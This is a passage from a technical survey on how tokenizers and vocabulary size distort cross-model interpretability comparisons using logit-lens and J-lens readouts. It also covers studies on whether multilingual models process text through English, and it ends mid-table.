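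Leading spaces can cause an analyst to miscount a word's tokens when looking it up. Tokenizers based on SentencePiece, a widely used software library, may add a word-start token to a string that they process on its own, so the string seems to need one more token than it takes inside a sentence.

A multilingual vocabulary may not have whole words in every script. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) looked for nouns that are single tokens in Spanish, Chinese, German and French. The tokenizer of XLM-R, a multilingual model, had none in Chinese, so that part of the study excluded both XLM-R models. It included Qwen2.5, which had enough of these nouns.

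Even vocabularies of the same size in the same language can have little in common. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) compares five English vocabularies of 128,000 tokens each. Methods that build tokens by merging produced similar vocabularies, but these overlapped less with the vocabularies from top-down methods.

### Choosing the position to read

Two simplified tokenizers would split the made-up sentence "All 482 fish reached Hawaii alive" differently. Tokenizer A splits numbers into single digits and splits "Hawaii" as Llama 2 does. Tokenizer B groups digits as Phi-4 does and has a single token for "Hawaii". Both treat the space before a number as a separate token.

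| Position | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `All` | `All` |
| 2 | `_` | `_` |
| 3 | `4` | `482` |
| 4 | `8` | `_fish` |
| 5 | `2` | `_reached` |
| 6 | `_fish` | `_Hawaii` |
| 7 | `_reached` | `_alive` |
| 8 | `_Hawai` | |
| 9 | `i` | |
| 10 | `_alive` | |

An analyst who reads position 6 in both models compares a token for the fish in A with "Hawaii" in B. Using relative positions doesn't fix this, because "Hawaii" ends 90% of the way through A's sequence and 86% of the way through B's. Counting back from the end works here, but only because "alive" is one token in both models.

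Character positions are more reliable, since both models receive the same text. The analyst should tokenize the whole sentence, find which characters each token covers, and read at the token that contains the last letter of the word. When the concept is an unstated step in a question, no word in the text corresponds to it, so the natural place to read is the final token of the prompt. Both prompts should end in the same string, and the analyst should check that neither tokenizer merges it with the text before it. *LLM-as-Jev* uses a similar check before adding an answer to a prompt, and finds that ending the prompt with an opening bracket prevents merges in all the tokenizers it examined.

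The number of positions should also match. If an analyst takes the best rank over all the tokens of "Hawaii", a tokenizer that splits the word into two tokens provides two ranks to choose from, while one that keeps it whole provides only one.

Combining a word's fragments in different ways can even reverse a comparison. *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (2026) studies classifiers that label words in Amharic and Hausa. It compares reading only the first token of each word with averaging the states of all its tokens. For a tokenizer $X$, the gain from averaging is

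$$\Gamma(X) = S_{\text{pool}}(X) - S_{\text{first}}(X)$$

where each $S$ is the classifier's score under that way of reading. Suppose averaging raises the score from 60 to 70 with one tokenizer and from 65 to 66 with another. The second tokenizer leads by 5 points when the classifier reads first tokens, and the first leads by 4 when it averages.

The paper's mathematical model predicts that averaging helps more as words break into more pieces, but hurts if the first token already represents the word. If context has strongly shaped all the fragments' states, whether to average should matter little. That last prediction concerns encoders, which use context from both directions. In a left-to-right model, detokenization finishes at the last fragment, so that fragment's state is still the one to read.

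The distance between a word and the reading position also matters. Wang repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured how likely a model was to produce it again. Right after the repetitions, the probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off in the three models Wang tested there. In a new sentence that followed, it rose and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B it averaged 0.22 after three copies and 0.07 after thirty, and words lost probability on average in all 13 models. Although these are output probabilities rather than lens readouts, they suggest that reading one model at a word and another a clause later could produce a difference in either direction.

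### Choosing the test words

The easiest way to get a large sample is to test each model on every word that its own tokenizer keeps whole. Wang began with 261 English nouns, chosen to balance concrete with abstract words and common with rare ones. Each model's tokenizer kept between 182 and 258 of these nouns whole, and about 168 were single tokens in every model. Wang used each model's own list to show that the effect occurred in that model, and used the shared words for a regression across models. This division seems right because a claim about one model doesn't depend on which words another tokenizer splits.

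*Instruction Capacity* (2026) argues that models can be compared without a common word list. It builds prompts from 2,220 words that are single tokens in two OpenAI tokenizers and Qwen2.5's. For a model with another tokenizer, it proposes building a new list by the same rules, reasoning that averaging over random sets of words makes the results comparable.

Averaging over random draws removes the variation between draws but not a systematic difference between the lists. Suppose two models both score 80% on common words and 40% on rarer ones. If common words make up 90% of the first model's list and 60% of the second's, the averages are 76% and 64%. More draws would only make the estimates of those averages more precise. This problem matters less for *Instruction Capacity*, which uses words as neutral material to test how many instructions a model can follow, than for a lens study, which examines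 the words themselves.

Comparing models on a shared set of words removes the difference between their vocabularies. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compared 23 models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. From the 40,000 most frequent English words, they kept 13,369 that are single tokens, with a leading space, in all five tokenizers. They also required each to be a lower-case dictionary word of at least four letters and excluded function words such as "the", so the tokenizers account for only part of the reduction.

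Keeping only words that every tokenizer encodes as a single token biases the sample toward words that are frequent in every tokenizer's training text. Murphy and Brostow took 150 words from each tenth of the frequency range and removed 44 unsuitable ones, leaving 1,456 words, of which 939 were nouns. This stops the most common words from dominating, but the sample still excludes any word that one of the tokenizers splits. Results barely changed when they used random subsets, but those subsets came from the same pool, so the check can't show whether excluded words such as "blackmail" or "photosynthesis" would behave like the included ones.

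The loss can be much worse for a specialized list. Murphy and Brostow also needed names for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and only 161 were single tokens in all the language models. An analyst interested in sabotage or prompt injection should count how many terms on the list remain in the shared set before treating a result from that set as evidence about either topic.

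Each added model can shrink the shared set further, as the model with a non-Latin vocabulary did in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*. That paper suggests using a separate shared set for each pair of models. This keeps more words, but each pair is then tested on different words, so an analyst can't rank the models by combining the results. The paper's other precautions, which are easy to copy, were to fix its 4,090 candidate strings before running any model and to match tokens across models by their strings, not their ID numbers.

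A third choice is to keep every word and score whole phrases, for instance with directions from carrier prompts. Of the three choices, only this one can include most of the terms a safety researcher cares about. The analyst should use it for every word, including those with their own tokens. Otherwise "blackmail" gets a token score in one model and a carrier-prompt score in the other, which aren't on the same scale. Whole-phrase scoring also introduces errors that may be larger in some models than in others.

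The shared set is the better default for a general comparison because it needs the fewest assumptions. Whole-phrase scoring is usually worth the extra error when a claim is about particular concepts, since the shared set may contain none of them.

### How vocabulary size affects the measures

If a lens ranked tokens at random, the probability that a given word would reach the top ten would be 0.031% with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (10/32,000) and 0.0039% with one of 256,000 (10/256,000). Both are negligible compared with a hit rate of 40%. Chance matters more when a hit at any layer or position counts. With 30 layers and four positions, a word has 120 opportunities to reach the top ten, and the chance rates rise to about 3.7% and 0.5% if those opportunities are independent. The true rates would be lower because neighbouring layers give similar readouts.

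Vocabulary size affects a target word's rank more through competition than through chance. A larger vocabulary may contain more spellings and related words that can push the target down, as in the Paris example. One possible correction is to divide each rank by the vocabulary size, so that the top 10 of 32,000 tokens corresponds to the top 80 of 256,000. This overcorrects if most of the extra tokens are in scripts that never compete in an English sentence. A word that ranks 12th in both models would then appear to rank eight times better in the larger vocabulary. Ranking only the shared words, with one entry for each, gives the target the same competitors in both models.

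Probabilities depend on vocabulary size because the softmax divides by a sum over every token. Suppose the target's logit is 8 higher than that of every other token, which makes it $e^8$, or about 2,981, times as probable as any of them. Its probability is

$$\frac{2981}{2981+31999}=8.5\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{2981}{2981+255999}=1.2\%$$

A threshold of 5% would detect the concept only in the first model. Rescaling the probabilities so that the 13,369 shared words sum to one gives 18% in both models. The analyst should report the shared words' total probability before rescaling, because the 18% means little if that total was tiny.

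The same probability can correspond to different ranks, even within a single model. *LLM Microscope* (2025) points out that a token with a probability of 0.01 may rank first when the context is ambiguous and much lower when it isn't.

Entropy measures how widely a readout spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

The entropy of a logit-lens distribution is highest when all tokens are equally likely, at $\log_2 32{,}000 = 14.97$ bits for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and $\log_2 256{,}000 = 17.97$ bits for one of 256,000. Entropy at an uninformative early layer can therefore differ by three bits between models solely because of vocabulary size. Dividing each entropy by its maximum removes this difference in early layers but introduces an error in later ones. If both models have narrowed the next token down to four equally likely candidates, the entropy is 2 bits in each, but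 the divided values are 0.13 and 0.11.

In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families using logit-lens entropies that were not normalized for vocabulary size. The curves of entropy across layers clustered by family rather than size. Entropy in GPT models started high and gradually fell, while in Llama models it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell at the end. Ali and colleagues attribute the clusters to architecture and training.

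Vocabulary size could account for some of the distance between clusters, since models in a family usually share a tokenizer. It can't by itself explain why one family's entropy curve starts high and another's starts low, because changing the maximum possible entropy doesn't turn a falling curve into a rising one. The lens might explain the difference, because in an early layer a poorly fitting logit lens can put nearly all its probability on a meaningless token, which gives a low entropy even if the model hasn't narrowed down its prediction.

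The usual measure of divergence from the final output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_v p_v \log_2 (p_v/q_v)$, where $p$ is the model's final distribution and $q$ is the lens's. If the lens's distribution is uniform and the model's final distribution puts all its probability on one token, the divergence is again 15 or 18 bits, depending on vocabulary size. Spelling variants can also increase the divergence. Suppose the model's final distribution gives 0.9 to `_Paris` and 0.1 to `Paris`, and the lens gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.53 bits, although both distributions put all their probability on the same word. Summing the probabilities of the two spellings before computing the divergence brings it to zero.

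The layer of first appearance is the layer where a score first crosses a threshold, so it has the same problems as that score. Its precision also depends on the number of layers. One layer is 8% of the depth of a 12-layer model but less than 2% of the depth of a 64-layer model, so a 5-point difference in relative depth between the two may not be meaningful. Thresholds matched across models are easier to justify than a round number. To match them, the analyst can run both models on prompts without the concept and set each model's threshold so that, say, 1% of those prompts exceed it.

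| Measure | Correction that helps | What remains uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k hit rate, rank | rank the shared words only, one entry per word | a lens's preference for common words |
| Probability | rescale over the shared words, or compare the odds of two words | how widely each model spreads its logits |
| Entropy | compute it over the shared words | whatever the state represents outside them |
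| Divergence from the final output | add up spellings, and use a bounded measure | how well each lens fits |
| Layer of first appearance | set thresholds on control prompts, and use percentage depth | how early each model assembles split words |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average, can't exceed one bit, whatever the vocabulary.

Standardizing the logits, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, can reduce the difference in spread. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) reports that GPT-2's standardized logits, sorted by size, follow nearly the same curve in different contexts. But the highest standardized logit still depends on vocabulary size. Among 32,000 random draws from a normal distribution, the largest is typically about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, and among 256,000 it is about 4.6.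 A target token with a standardized logit of 4.5 would therefore exceed the typical maximum from pure noise in a 32,000-token vocabulary, but not in a 256,000-token one.

Measures that compare sets of tokens can accidentally measure the size of the sets. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* first recorded which tokens each model would continue to repeat after seeing them twice. It then counted the tokens on which two models differed. If the sets are $A$ and $B$, the count is

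$$|A| + |B| - 2\,|A \cap B|$$

When two sets share few members, the distance between them is mostly the sum of their sizes, and this sum explained about 83% of the variation in the measured distances. One small RWKV model was much closer to a Pythia model (69) than to a larger RWKV model (412). The paper then compared, token by token, which other token each model produced, and its accuracy at identifying a model's family rose from 58% to 83%. Comparing the sets of tokens above a probability threshold in two readouts could have the same problem of mostly measuring the sizes of the sets.

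### Comparing relations between words

Murphy and Brostow avoid most of these problems by not comparing ranks or probabilities at all. They ask whether two models arrange the same words in the same way. Each word $w$ has a row $u_w$ in the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the final normalization, and the J-lens turns it into a direction at layer $\ell$:

$$v_w = J_\ell^{\top} u_w$$

To a first approximation, nudging the hidden state along $v_w$ is the most effective way to make the model produce $w$. For each model, Murphy and Brostow subtracted the average direction and computed the cosine between the directions for every pair of words. This gives a 1,456 × 1,456 table, in which "dog" should be closer to "puppy" than to "carburetor". The table doesn't depend on how many other tokens the vocabulary contains. They compared tables using a version of centred kernel alignment (CKA), which gives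 1 for proportional tables and averages about 0 for unrelated ones.

Average agreement between models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of the depth. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. Much of the agreement is already in the unembedding matrices, which score 0.64 without any lens. Replacing the trained layers with random ones while keeping the trained unembedding gave 0.57, so the trained layers contribute. Removing the part of the agreement that word co-occurrence in ordinary text can explain left 0.72.

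They also tested whether the agreement matters in practice. Using 6,000 shared words, they fitted a rotation that maps one model's directions onto another's. They then mapped the directions for 300 new words and used them to steer the second model. The side effects on other words resembled those of the second model's own directions, with a rank correlation of 0.78 at mid-depth and 0.72 in late layers. With an unrestricted linear map, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.78.

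This is good evidence that the five families organize common English words similarly despite their different tokenizers. It doesn't cover words that tokenizers split, and it doesn't show which concepts are active on a given prompt. Two models could have identical tables even if a question that mentions webs activates "spider" in only one of them.

Gemma 3 was the exception, with agreement of only 0.66 to 0.71 with other families, lower than any other family at every size. Its very large vocabulary might explain this, but it is also the only family whose J-lens directions had a few coordinates with extreme variance, and its models with 4 billion or more parameters also process images. The smallest Gemma 3 model doesn't process images and still scored low, so image processing can't be the whole explanation, but the other two explanations remain possible.

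### Family differences unrelated to the tokenizer

Some models limit their final logits with a *softcap*. Gemma 2, for example, replaces each logit $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$. Logits of 40 and 20 become 26.1 and 17.5, so a gap of 20 shrinks to 8.6. The cap changes probabilities and entropies but not ranks. A lens that omits it will show more extreme probabilities than the model would produce from the same logits.

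Model families also differ in their final normalization. One common type subtracts the state's mean before rescaling and another doesn't, and both multiply each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Gong and colleagues write the J-lens logit so that the gain is part of each token's direction and the rescaling is one divisor shared by all tokens. An analyst can therefore skip the divisor when ranking tokens for one state, but skipping the gain can change the ranking. In the invented example from the first section, gains of 0.5 and 8 would turn the normalized state (1.4, 0.2) into (0.7, 1.6), and `_blue` would then score 1.6 and `_red` 1.5.

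Matching models by percentage depth is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that they are at the same stage of processing. *RepBench* (2026) fits a separate J-lens to each of four models and scores it at about a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth.

| Model | Quarter | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.624 | 0.661 | 0.687 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.536 | 0.606 | 0.658 |
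| Gemma-4-12B | 0.520 | 0.627 | 0.617 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.543 | 0.556 | 0.625 |

Gemma-4-12B ranks last at a quarter of the depth, second at half and last again at three quarters. It therefore ranks above Gemma-2-9B if the models are compared at their midpoints, but below it at three quarters. Reporting the whole curve avoids having to choose a depth. Part of the difference between models may come from how well each lens fits, since an average Jacobian can describe one model's layers more accurately than another's.

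### The J-lens on GPT-2 and other open models

Other researchers soon tried the J-lens on models other than Claude. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced an online version for 12 open models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, and fitted lenses for 36. When a Qwen model was asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the lens showed "spiders". Lin and Chanin noticed that swaps in smaller models easily went too far and worked better over fewer layers. These observations are informal, and the post doesn't compare families.

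*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a replication by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In a version posted on a forum, he reports that his group reproduced several of the findings on Qwen3.6-27B with a lens fitted to only 25 short passages.

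The same forum post describes a preliminary result in which the vocabulary matters. Qwen's tokenizer stores some Chinese phrases as single tokens, including one that means "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in readouts on ambiguous English text, such as an unexpected line break that suggests a poem. Pushing the hidden states away from them made the model worse at working out what kind of text it was reading. Nanda suspects that other models represent something similar but have no single token for it. If so, a readout from a model with an English vocabulary might show no sign of the concept even when the model represents it.

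Another forum post, by a self-described beginner, reports that the J-lens fails on GPT-2. The test compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the next size up, with a virtual tie at the other. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 didn't help. The J-lens also did worse, at the layer tested, when the targets were tokens further ahead. This matters more because the J-lens averages over later positions. These results haven't been peer reviewed, and the test didn't include unstated reasoning steps, which are the J-lens's main use.

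Comparing GPT-2 with Qwen doesn't show that the J-lens needs a larger vocabulary, because the models also differ in size, training data, architecture and age, and the two groups used different tests. Within GPT-2, both lenses use the same unembedding matrix, so the vocabulary alone can't explain why one beats the other.

The fitting procedure had a large effect even with the tokenizer held fixed. In the same forum post, leaving out the first 32 tokens of each fitting passage improved the J-lens's typical rank for the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 408. Subtracting a bias in the lens output that favours common tokens worsened the logit lens's rank for the correct token at the first layer from 43 to 910. Making either choice differently for two model families could produce a gap in rank that looks like a difference between their tokenizers.

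Comparing OPT with GPT-2 is a more direct check, because they use the same tokenizer. The logit lens works well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found that on the smallest OPT model it often just repeats the input token. Something other than the tokenizer must account for that difference.

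## Testing the lens itself: do multilingual models work in English?

The tokenizer couldn't explain the gap between OPT and GPT-2, so an analyst also has to test the lens. The dispute over whether multilingual models work in English shows how to do this. When a model trained mostly on English answers in Chinese, the logit lens often shows English words in the middle layers, and some people have concluded that such models work in English and translate only at the end. Researchers tested this on Llama 2, extended the claim to models with other tokenizers and more multilingual training, and then re-examined it with methods that don't depend on the vocabulary.

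### English words in the middle of Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied the three sizes of Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They applied the logit lens to the last token of each prompt, layer by layer, on three tasks with one-word answers:

- In the translation task, the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", and the model has to supply the Chinese word for flower, 花.
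- In the repetition task, the prompt repeats four Chinese words and the model has to repeat a fifth.
- In the cloze task, the model fills a gap in a sentence, for example one about an object used to play soccer and basketball.

"Do Llamas Work in English?" avoids the tuned lens because a lens fitted to the model's final output would learn to predict Chinese tokens at earlier layers, which could erase any sign of English in the intermediate layers.

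In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English translation had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply, while the Chinese word's grew slowly and overtook it only in the last few layers. In the largest model, the English word was more probable from about layer 41 to layer 70 of 80. The entropy of the readout fell from about 14 bits, close to the maximum for 32,000 tokens, to between 1 and 2 bits as the English word's probability rose.

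German, French and Russian gave the same pattern, and so did Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. The exception was repetition in Chinese, where the Chinese word rose alongside the English one.

### What the word list controls for

Wendler and colleagues searched Llama 2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translations are also single tokens, and found 139, mostly nouns. They translated the list into the other languages and dropped every word that shares its first token with the English word. For example, "photograph" and the French "photographier" both begin with `photo`, so a high score for `photo` wouldn't show which language the model was predicting. To cover spelling variants, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word, with or without a leading space.

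The controls are weaker outside Chinese. Only 45 of the 104 German words, 31 of the 56 French words and 15 of the 115 Russian words are single tokens, so the Russian scores are mostly for word fragments.

The sums also cover different numbers of tokens. The sum for "flower" includes `f`, `fl`, `flow` and several others, while the sum for 花 includes its own token and the first byte of its encoding. In the noisy early layers, ten extra tokens at 1/32,000 each add only 0.03%. The extra tokens would matter if `f` or `fl` had a high probability for another reason, such as the French word "fleur" in the prompt. This is unlikely, because Wendler and colleagues report that the source language's probability stayed at zero throughout.

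They suggest that tokenization explains the Chinese exception in the repetition task. Every Chinese word tested has its own token, so the model may be able to copy it more directly. Their results for Estonian count against this explanation. Only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token, yet when Llama-2-7B repeated these words, Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese did.

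Like other shared word sets, the list also favours common words, so the results say little about rare ones.

### A concept that lies closer to English

Wendler and colleagues don't conclude that Llama 2 translates its input into English. They also measured how closely a hidden state $h$ lines up with the rows of the unembedding matrix, which they call *token energy*:

$$E(h)^2=\frac{\text{mean}_{v}\,\cos^2(h,u_v)}{\text{mean}_{v,v'}\,\cos^2(u_v,u_{v'})}$$

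Here $u_v$ is the row for token $v$, and the denominator measures how closely the rows line up with each other. In the 70B model, token energy stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as the readout switched from English to Chinese. So during the English phase, most of the state pointed in directions that have little effect on any token's score.

They interpret the middle layers as representing concepts, and suggest that English tokens lie closer to those concepts because the model saw so much English in training. An invented example, which leaves out normalization, shows how the lens could then read out English from a state that isn't specifically English. Suppose the first number in a state measures how strongly it represents flowers, and the second how strongly it pushes the output toward a Chinese word. The row for "flower" is (1, −0.2) and the row for 花 is (0.6, 0.8).

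| State | Score for "flower" | Score for 花 | Share of "flower" between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer (3, 0) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 77% |
| Late layer (3, 3) | 2.4 | 4.2 | 14% |

The middle state is neutral between languages, but the lens ranks the English word first because that word's unembedding row has a larger flower component.

Translating through English words would produce different errors from translating through concepts near English. English uses "bat" for both an animal and sports equipment, while Spanish has "murciélago" for the animal. A model that translated through the English word would sometimes turn "murciélago" into the Chinese word for a baseball bat, an error that wouldn't be expected if it translated through the concept. The logit lens can't distinguish these two routes, because the unembedding row for `bat` is the same for both senses.

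### From Llama 2 to Aya-23

If heavy exposure to English causes the pattern, a model with more balanced training should show less of it. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23, which Cohere trained on 23 languages. They compared it with Llama 3.1-8B and with Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama 2 with about 20,000 tokens added to its vocabulary and further training on Chinese text. Across 54 translation tasks, they added up the logit-lens probabilities of the answer and its synonyms in each of 13 languages.

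When translating from English to Chinese, Llama 3.1 showed English until the last layers, while Chinese-LLaMA-2 showed Chinese in most layers. Aya-23 showed English most strongly, but several other languages, including Japanese, appeared between layers 20 and 27. The paper reports that Aya-23 differed significantly from Llama 3.1 on eight of the 13 languages across all tasks, but it names only seven. Trinley and colleagues also cite earlier work by Schut, Gal and Farquhar, which found that English accounted for about 50% of the readouts in Aya-23 and 70% in Gemma-2-27B. Balanced training therefore seems to weaken the English signal without removing it.

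The English-to-Chinese example is a poor test of whether the model goes through English, because the English words could come straight from the prompt. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem in their main analysis by translating into Chinese from French, German and Russian.

The three models also have different tokenizers, so Trinley and colleagues' fixed probability threshold of 0.1 isn't equally strict for all of them. Chinese-LLaMA-2 was trained on more Chinese text than Llama 2 and has more Chinese tokens in its vocabulary, so its Chinese readouts could come from either change. A version of Llama 2 with the same extra training but the original vocabulary would separate the two effects.

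### Characters that belong to two languages

Some of the Japanese in Aya-23's readouts may appear only because Japanese is written partly in Chinese characters. Trinley and colleagues interpret the Japanese as a sign that the model draws on related languages when it translates into Chinese. But the character for mountain, 山, is the same in both languages, so if the lens gives that token a probability of 0.3, both languages score 0.3. The dataset was designed to keep such overlap small, though Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that some probably remains.

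In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in Japanese. Jinnai could identify Japanese in the written reasoning by looking for hiragana, which Chinese doesn't use. But a single token often contains only characters that Japanese and Chinese share, so for the logit lens Jinnai reported only English against non-English tokens.

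On that measure, the new model closely resembled the Japanese-adapted model it came from until the last few layers, where the new model moved towards non-English tokens and the older one towards English. Jinnai also reports, as an impression rather than a measurement, that the new model's tokens looked mostly Japanese from the early layers on, while the older model's included many Chinese ones.

Languages that share an alphabet have the same problem. For example, `an` is a word in English, French and German. The safest approach is to test words whose forms differ in all the languages being compared, such as "cloud", which is 云 in simplified Chinese and 雲 in Japanese. If this removes too many words, the analyst can put shared tokens in a separate category instead of dividing them between languages. Single-byte tokens belong in that category too, because the first byte of a Chinese character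 also begins thousands of others.

### A probe that doesn't use the vocabulary

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares three ways of assigning a language to the same hidden state: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a geometric probe that ignores the vocabulary and uses only the hidden state's position. It covers up to 12 models, from GPT-2 and Llama 2 to the strongly multilingual Apertus, and up to 27 languages.

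To build the probe, they ran each model on up to 100 prompts per language and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each language's hidden states at every layer. For a new state $h$, the probability of language $g$ is

$$q(g\mid h)=\frac{\mathcal N(h;\mu_g,\Sigma_g)}{\sum_{g'}\mathcal N(h;\mu_{g'},\Sigma_{g'})}$$

where $\mu_g$ is the average state for that language and $\Sigma_g$ describes how its states spread around the average. A state therefore counts as French if it lies where states from French text usually lie.

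Bayazit and colleagues first repeated the translation, repetition and cloze tasks with the logit lens. On translations between non-English languages, English remained a strong competitor in Llama 2, a weaker one in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus. Unlike Wendler and colleagues, they kept words that share a first token with their English translations. If the shared token `photo` has a probability of 0.8, English and French each get 0.8, and rescaling the two to sum to one gives 50% English even if the model is about to write French. A larger vocabulary may store more of these words whole, so the tokenizer could contribute to the drop in English from Llama 2 to Aya-23. It couldn't contribute for target languages such as Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, whose scripts share no letters with English.

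They then used exam questions in ten non-English languages. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from intermediate layers and identified their language with a separate classifier. The three methods disagreed systematically.

| Method | Evidence it uses | Result in later layers | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | tokens closest to the state | most English | languages whose tokens lie near middle-layer states |
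| Tuned lens | tokens after a map trained on the final output | mostly the language of the question | the output language |
| Geometric probe | position among states from each language | more of the question's language, less English | the input language |

The logit lens and the geometric probe differed most between 50% and 75% of the model's depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the lens still showed a good deal of English at these depths, while the probe already favoured the language of the question. The two methods also tended to disagree about the leading language at every stage of training that Bayazit and colleagues checked in OLMo-2 and Apertus, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens. Changing the subject of the questions or the list of candidate languages had modest effects.

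In Llama 2, the geometric probe sometimes assigned the state to English and sometimes to a third language. In Aya-23, it showed a marked but temporary rise in English. In Apertus, nearly all departures from the question's language were to languages other than English. In OLMo-2, the probe confidently assigned the state to one language at almost every layer. The English pattern in Llama 2 and Aya-23 therefore doesn't come entirely from the unembedding matrix, although it is weaker with the probe than with the logit lens.

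Nobody knows the true language of a hidden state, or whether it has one, so Bayazit and colleagues don't call the logit lens wrong. A state can lie among those from French text and still be closest to an English token. For instance, if we added a third number to the flower example to record that the prompt is in French, the probe would detect that number, but the lens would still rank "flower" first.

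The geometric probe also has weaknesses. It learns from states that models produce while reading each language, so it can recognize traces of the words just read, and it could also recognize how finely the tokenizer splits a language. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that script, tokenization and subject matter could affect the probe. They point to its stable results across subjects, which address the concern about subject matter but not the one about tokenization.

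The probe's confidence is also hard to interpret. The probe treats the coordinates of a state as independent, so slight differences in each can multiply into apparent certainty. If each of 200 coordinates favours French over English by a factor of only 1.05, the probe favours French by about 17,000 to 1.

### Changing the language of the fitting texts

A fitted lens can also pick up a language preference from the texts used to fit it. *Sparse Readout Prism* tests this by fitting J-lenses on texts in different languages and applying them to the same hidden states. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, on a Chinese prompt that asks for the capital of the UK, the top-ranked token is `London` with the lens fitted on English text and `伦敦` (London) with the lens fitted on Chinese text.

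The main comparisons used 80 prompts and 100 fitting texts per lens. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which two lenses ranked different tokens first, at four layers, from the earliest tested to the latest. The *ridge lens* is a fitted lens related to the tuned lens.

| Model | Lenses compared | Earliest | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | English and Chinese J-lens | 100 | 85 | 66 | 64 |
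| Ministral-3-8B | two English J-lenses | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | two Chinese J-lenses | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese J-lens | 80 | 66 | 51 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and German J-lens | 80 | 78 | 50 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese ridge lens | 91 | 94 | 78 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English J-lens and English ridge lens | 92 | 62 | 49 | 49 |

The essential control is refitting a lens on different texts in the same language. This changes the top token on at most 10% of prompts, so the much larger differences between English and Chinese fits must come from the language. A second pair of English and Chinese lenses on Ministral gave almost the same figures as the first. The paper has no such control for Qwen, but tripling the number of texts left the J-lens disagreement for that model about the same.

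A likely reason is that the J-lens averages effects over the texts used to fit it. On Chinese texts, strengthening a concept mostly makes Chinese words more probable, so averaging over them may make the lens translate concepts into Chinese.

On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most frequent script across the layers was Latin with the lens fitted on English texts and Chinese with the lens fitted on Chinese texts. An analyst using only one of these lenses could have concluded that the model works in the language of that lens's fitting texts. This split became less frequent with 300 texts per lens, and it didn't occur on control prompts whose answers were digits or names written identically in both languages. The result bears directly on Gurnee and colleagues' use of English J-lens tokens on a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model was working in English. It doesn't affect the Llama 2 experiment,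 which used the plain logit lens, because that lens isn't fitted on any texts.

The English and Chinese J-lenses match more closely in concept than in language. In the London example, the same feature of the unembedding matrix contributes most to both top tokens. When the two lenses ranked different tokens first, those tokens had the same leading feature 44% of the time on Qwen and 60% to 61% on Ministral. Over all prompts and layers, the similarity between the lenses' full sets of feature contributions averaged about 0.70 on both models, against less than 0.10 for pairs of different concepts. Two lenses fitted in the same language reached 0.98 to 0.99 on Ministral, so the fitting language also changes how much each feature contributes.

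These results are consistent with a shared concept that each lens converts into the language of the texts it was fitted on. They don't establish that the model is neutral between languages, because the shared features come from its unembedding matrix and may favour English in some other way.

### Evidence from patching

Intervention experiments provide some evidence that English plays an early role. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) looked for passages that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the hidden state at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, and let the model write its translation.

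In six pairs of directions, the good run translated into English and the bad run into another language. In Gemma-3-4B, copying the good run's state into the bad run had little effect before layer 15. Copying it around layer 16 made 68% to 94% of translations come out in English, depending on the pair. A state from an unrelated passage worked just as well, and so did adding the average difference between good and bad runs. The copied state therefore supplied a general signal to write English, with no detectable contribution from the content of the passage.

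Content began to transfer one layer later, at layer 17. When both runs translated into the same language, copying in a state from the right passage at that layer improved the translation, and copying in one from the wrong passage made it worse. On multiple-choice reading questions, copying the state from a run that had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. A state from a different question gave 26%, about the same as guessing.

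The same order appeared in two other models with different tokenizers. Each entry gives the layer and its relative depth.

| Model | Switch to English | Content transfers | Switch to another specific language |
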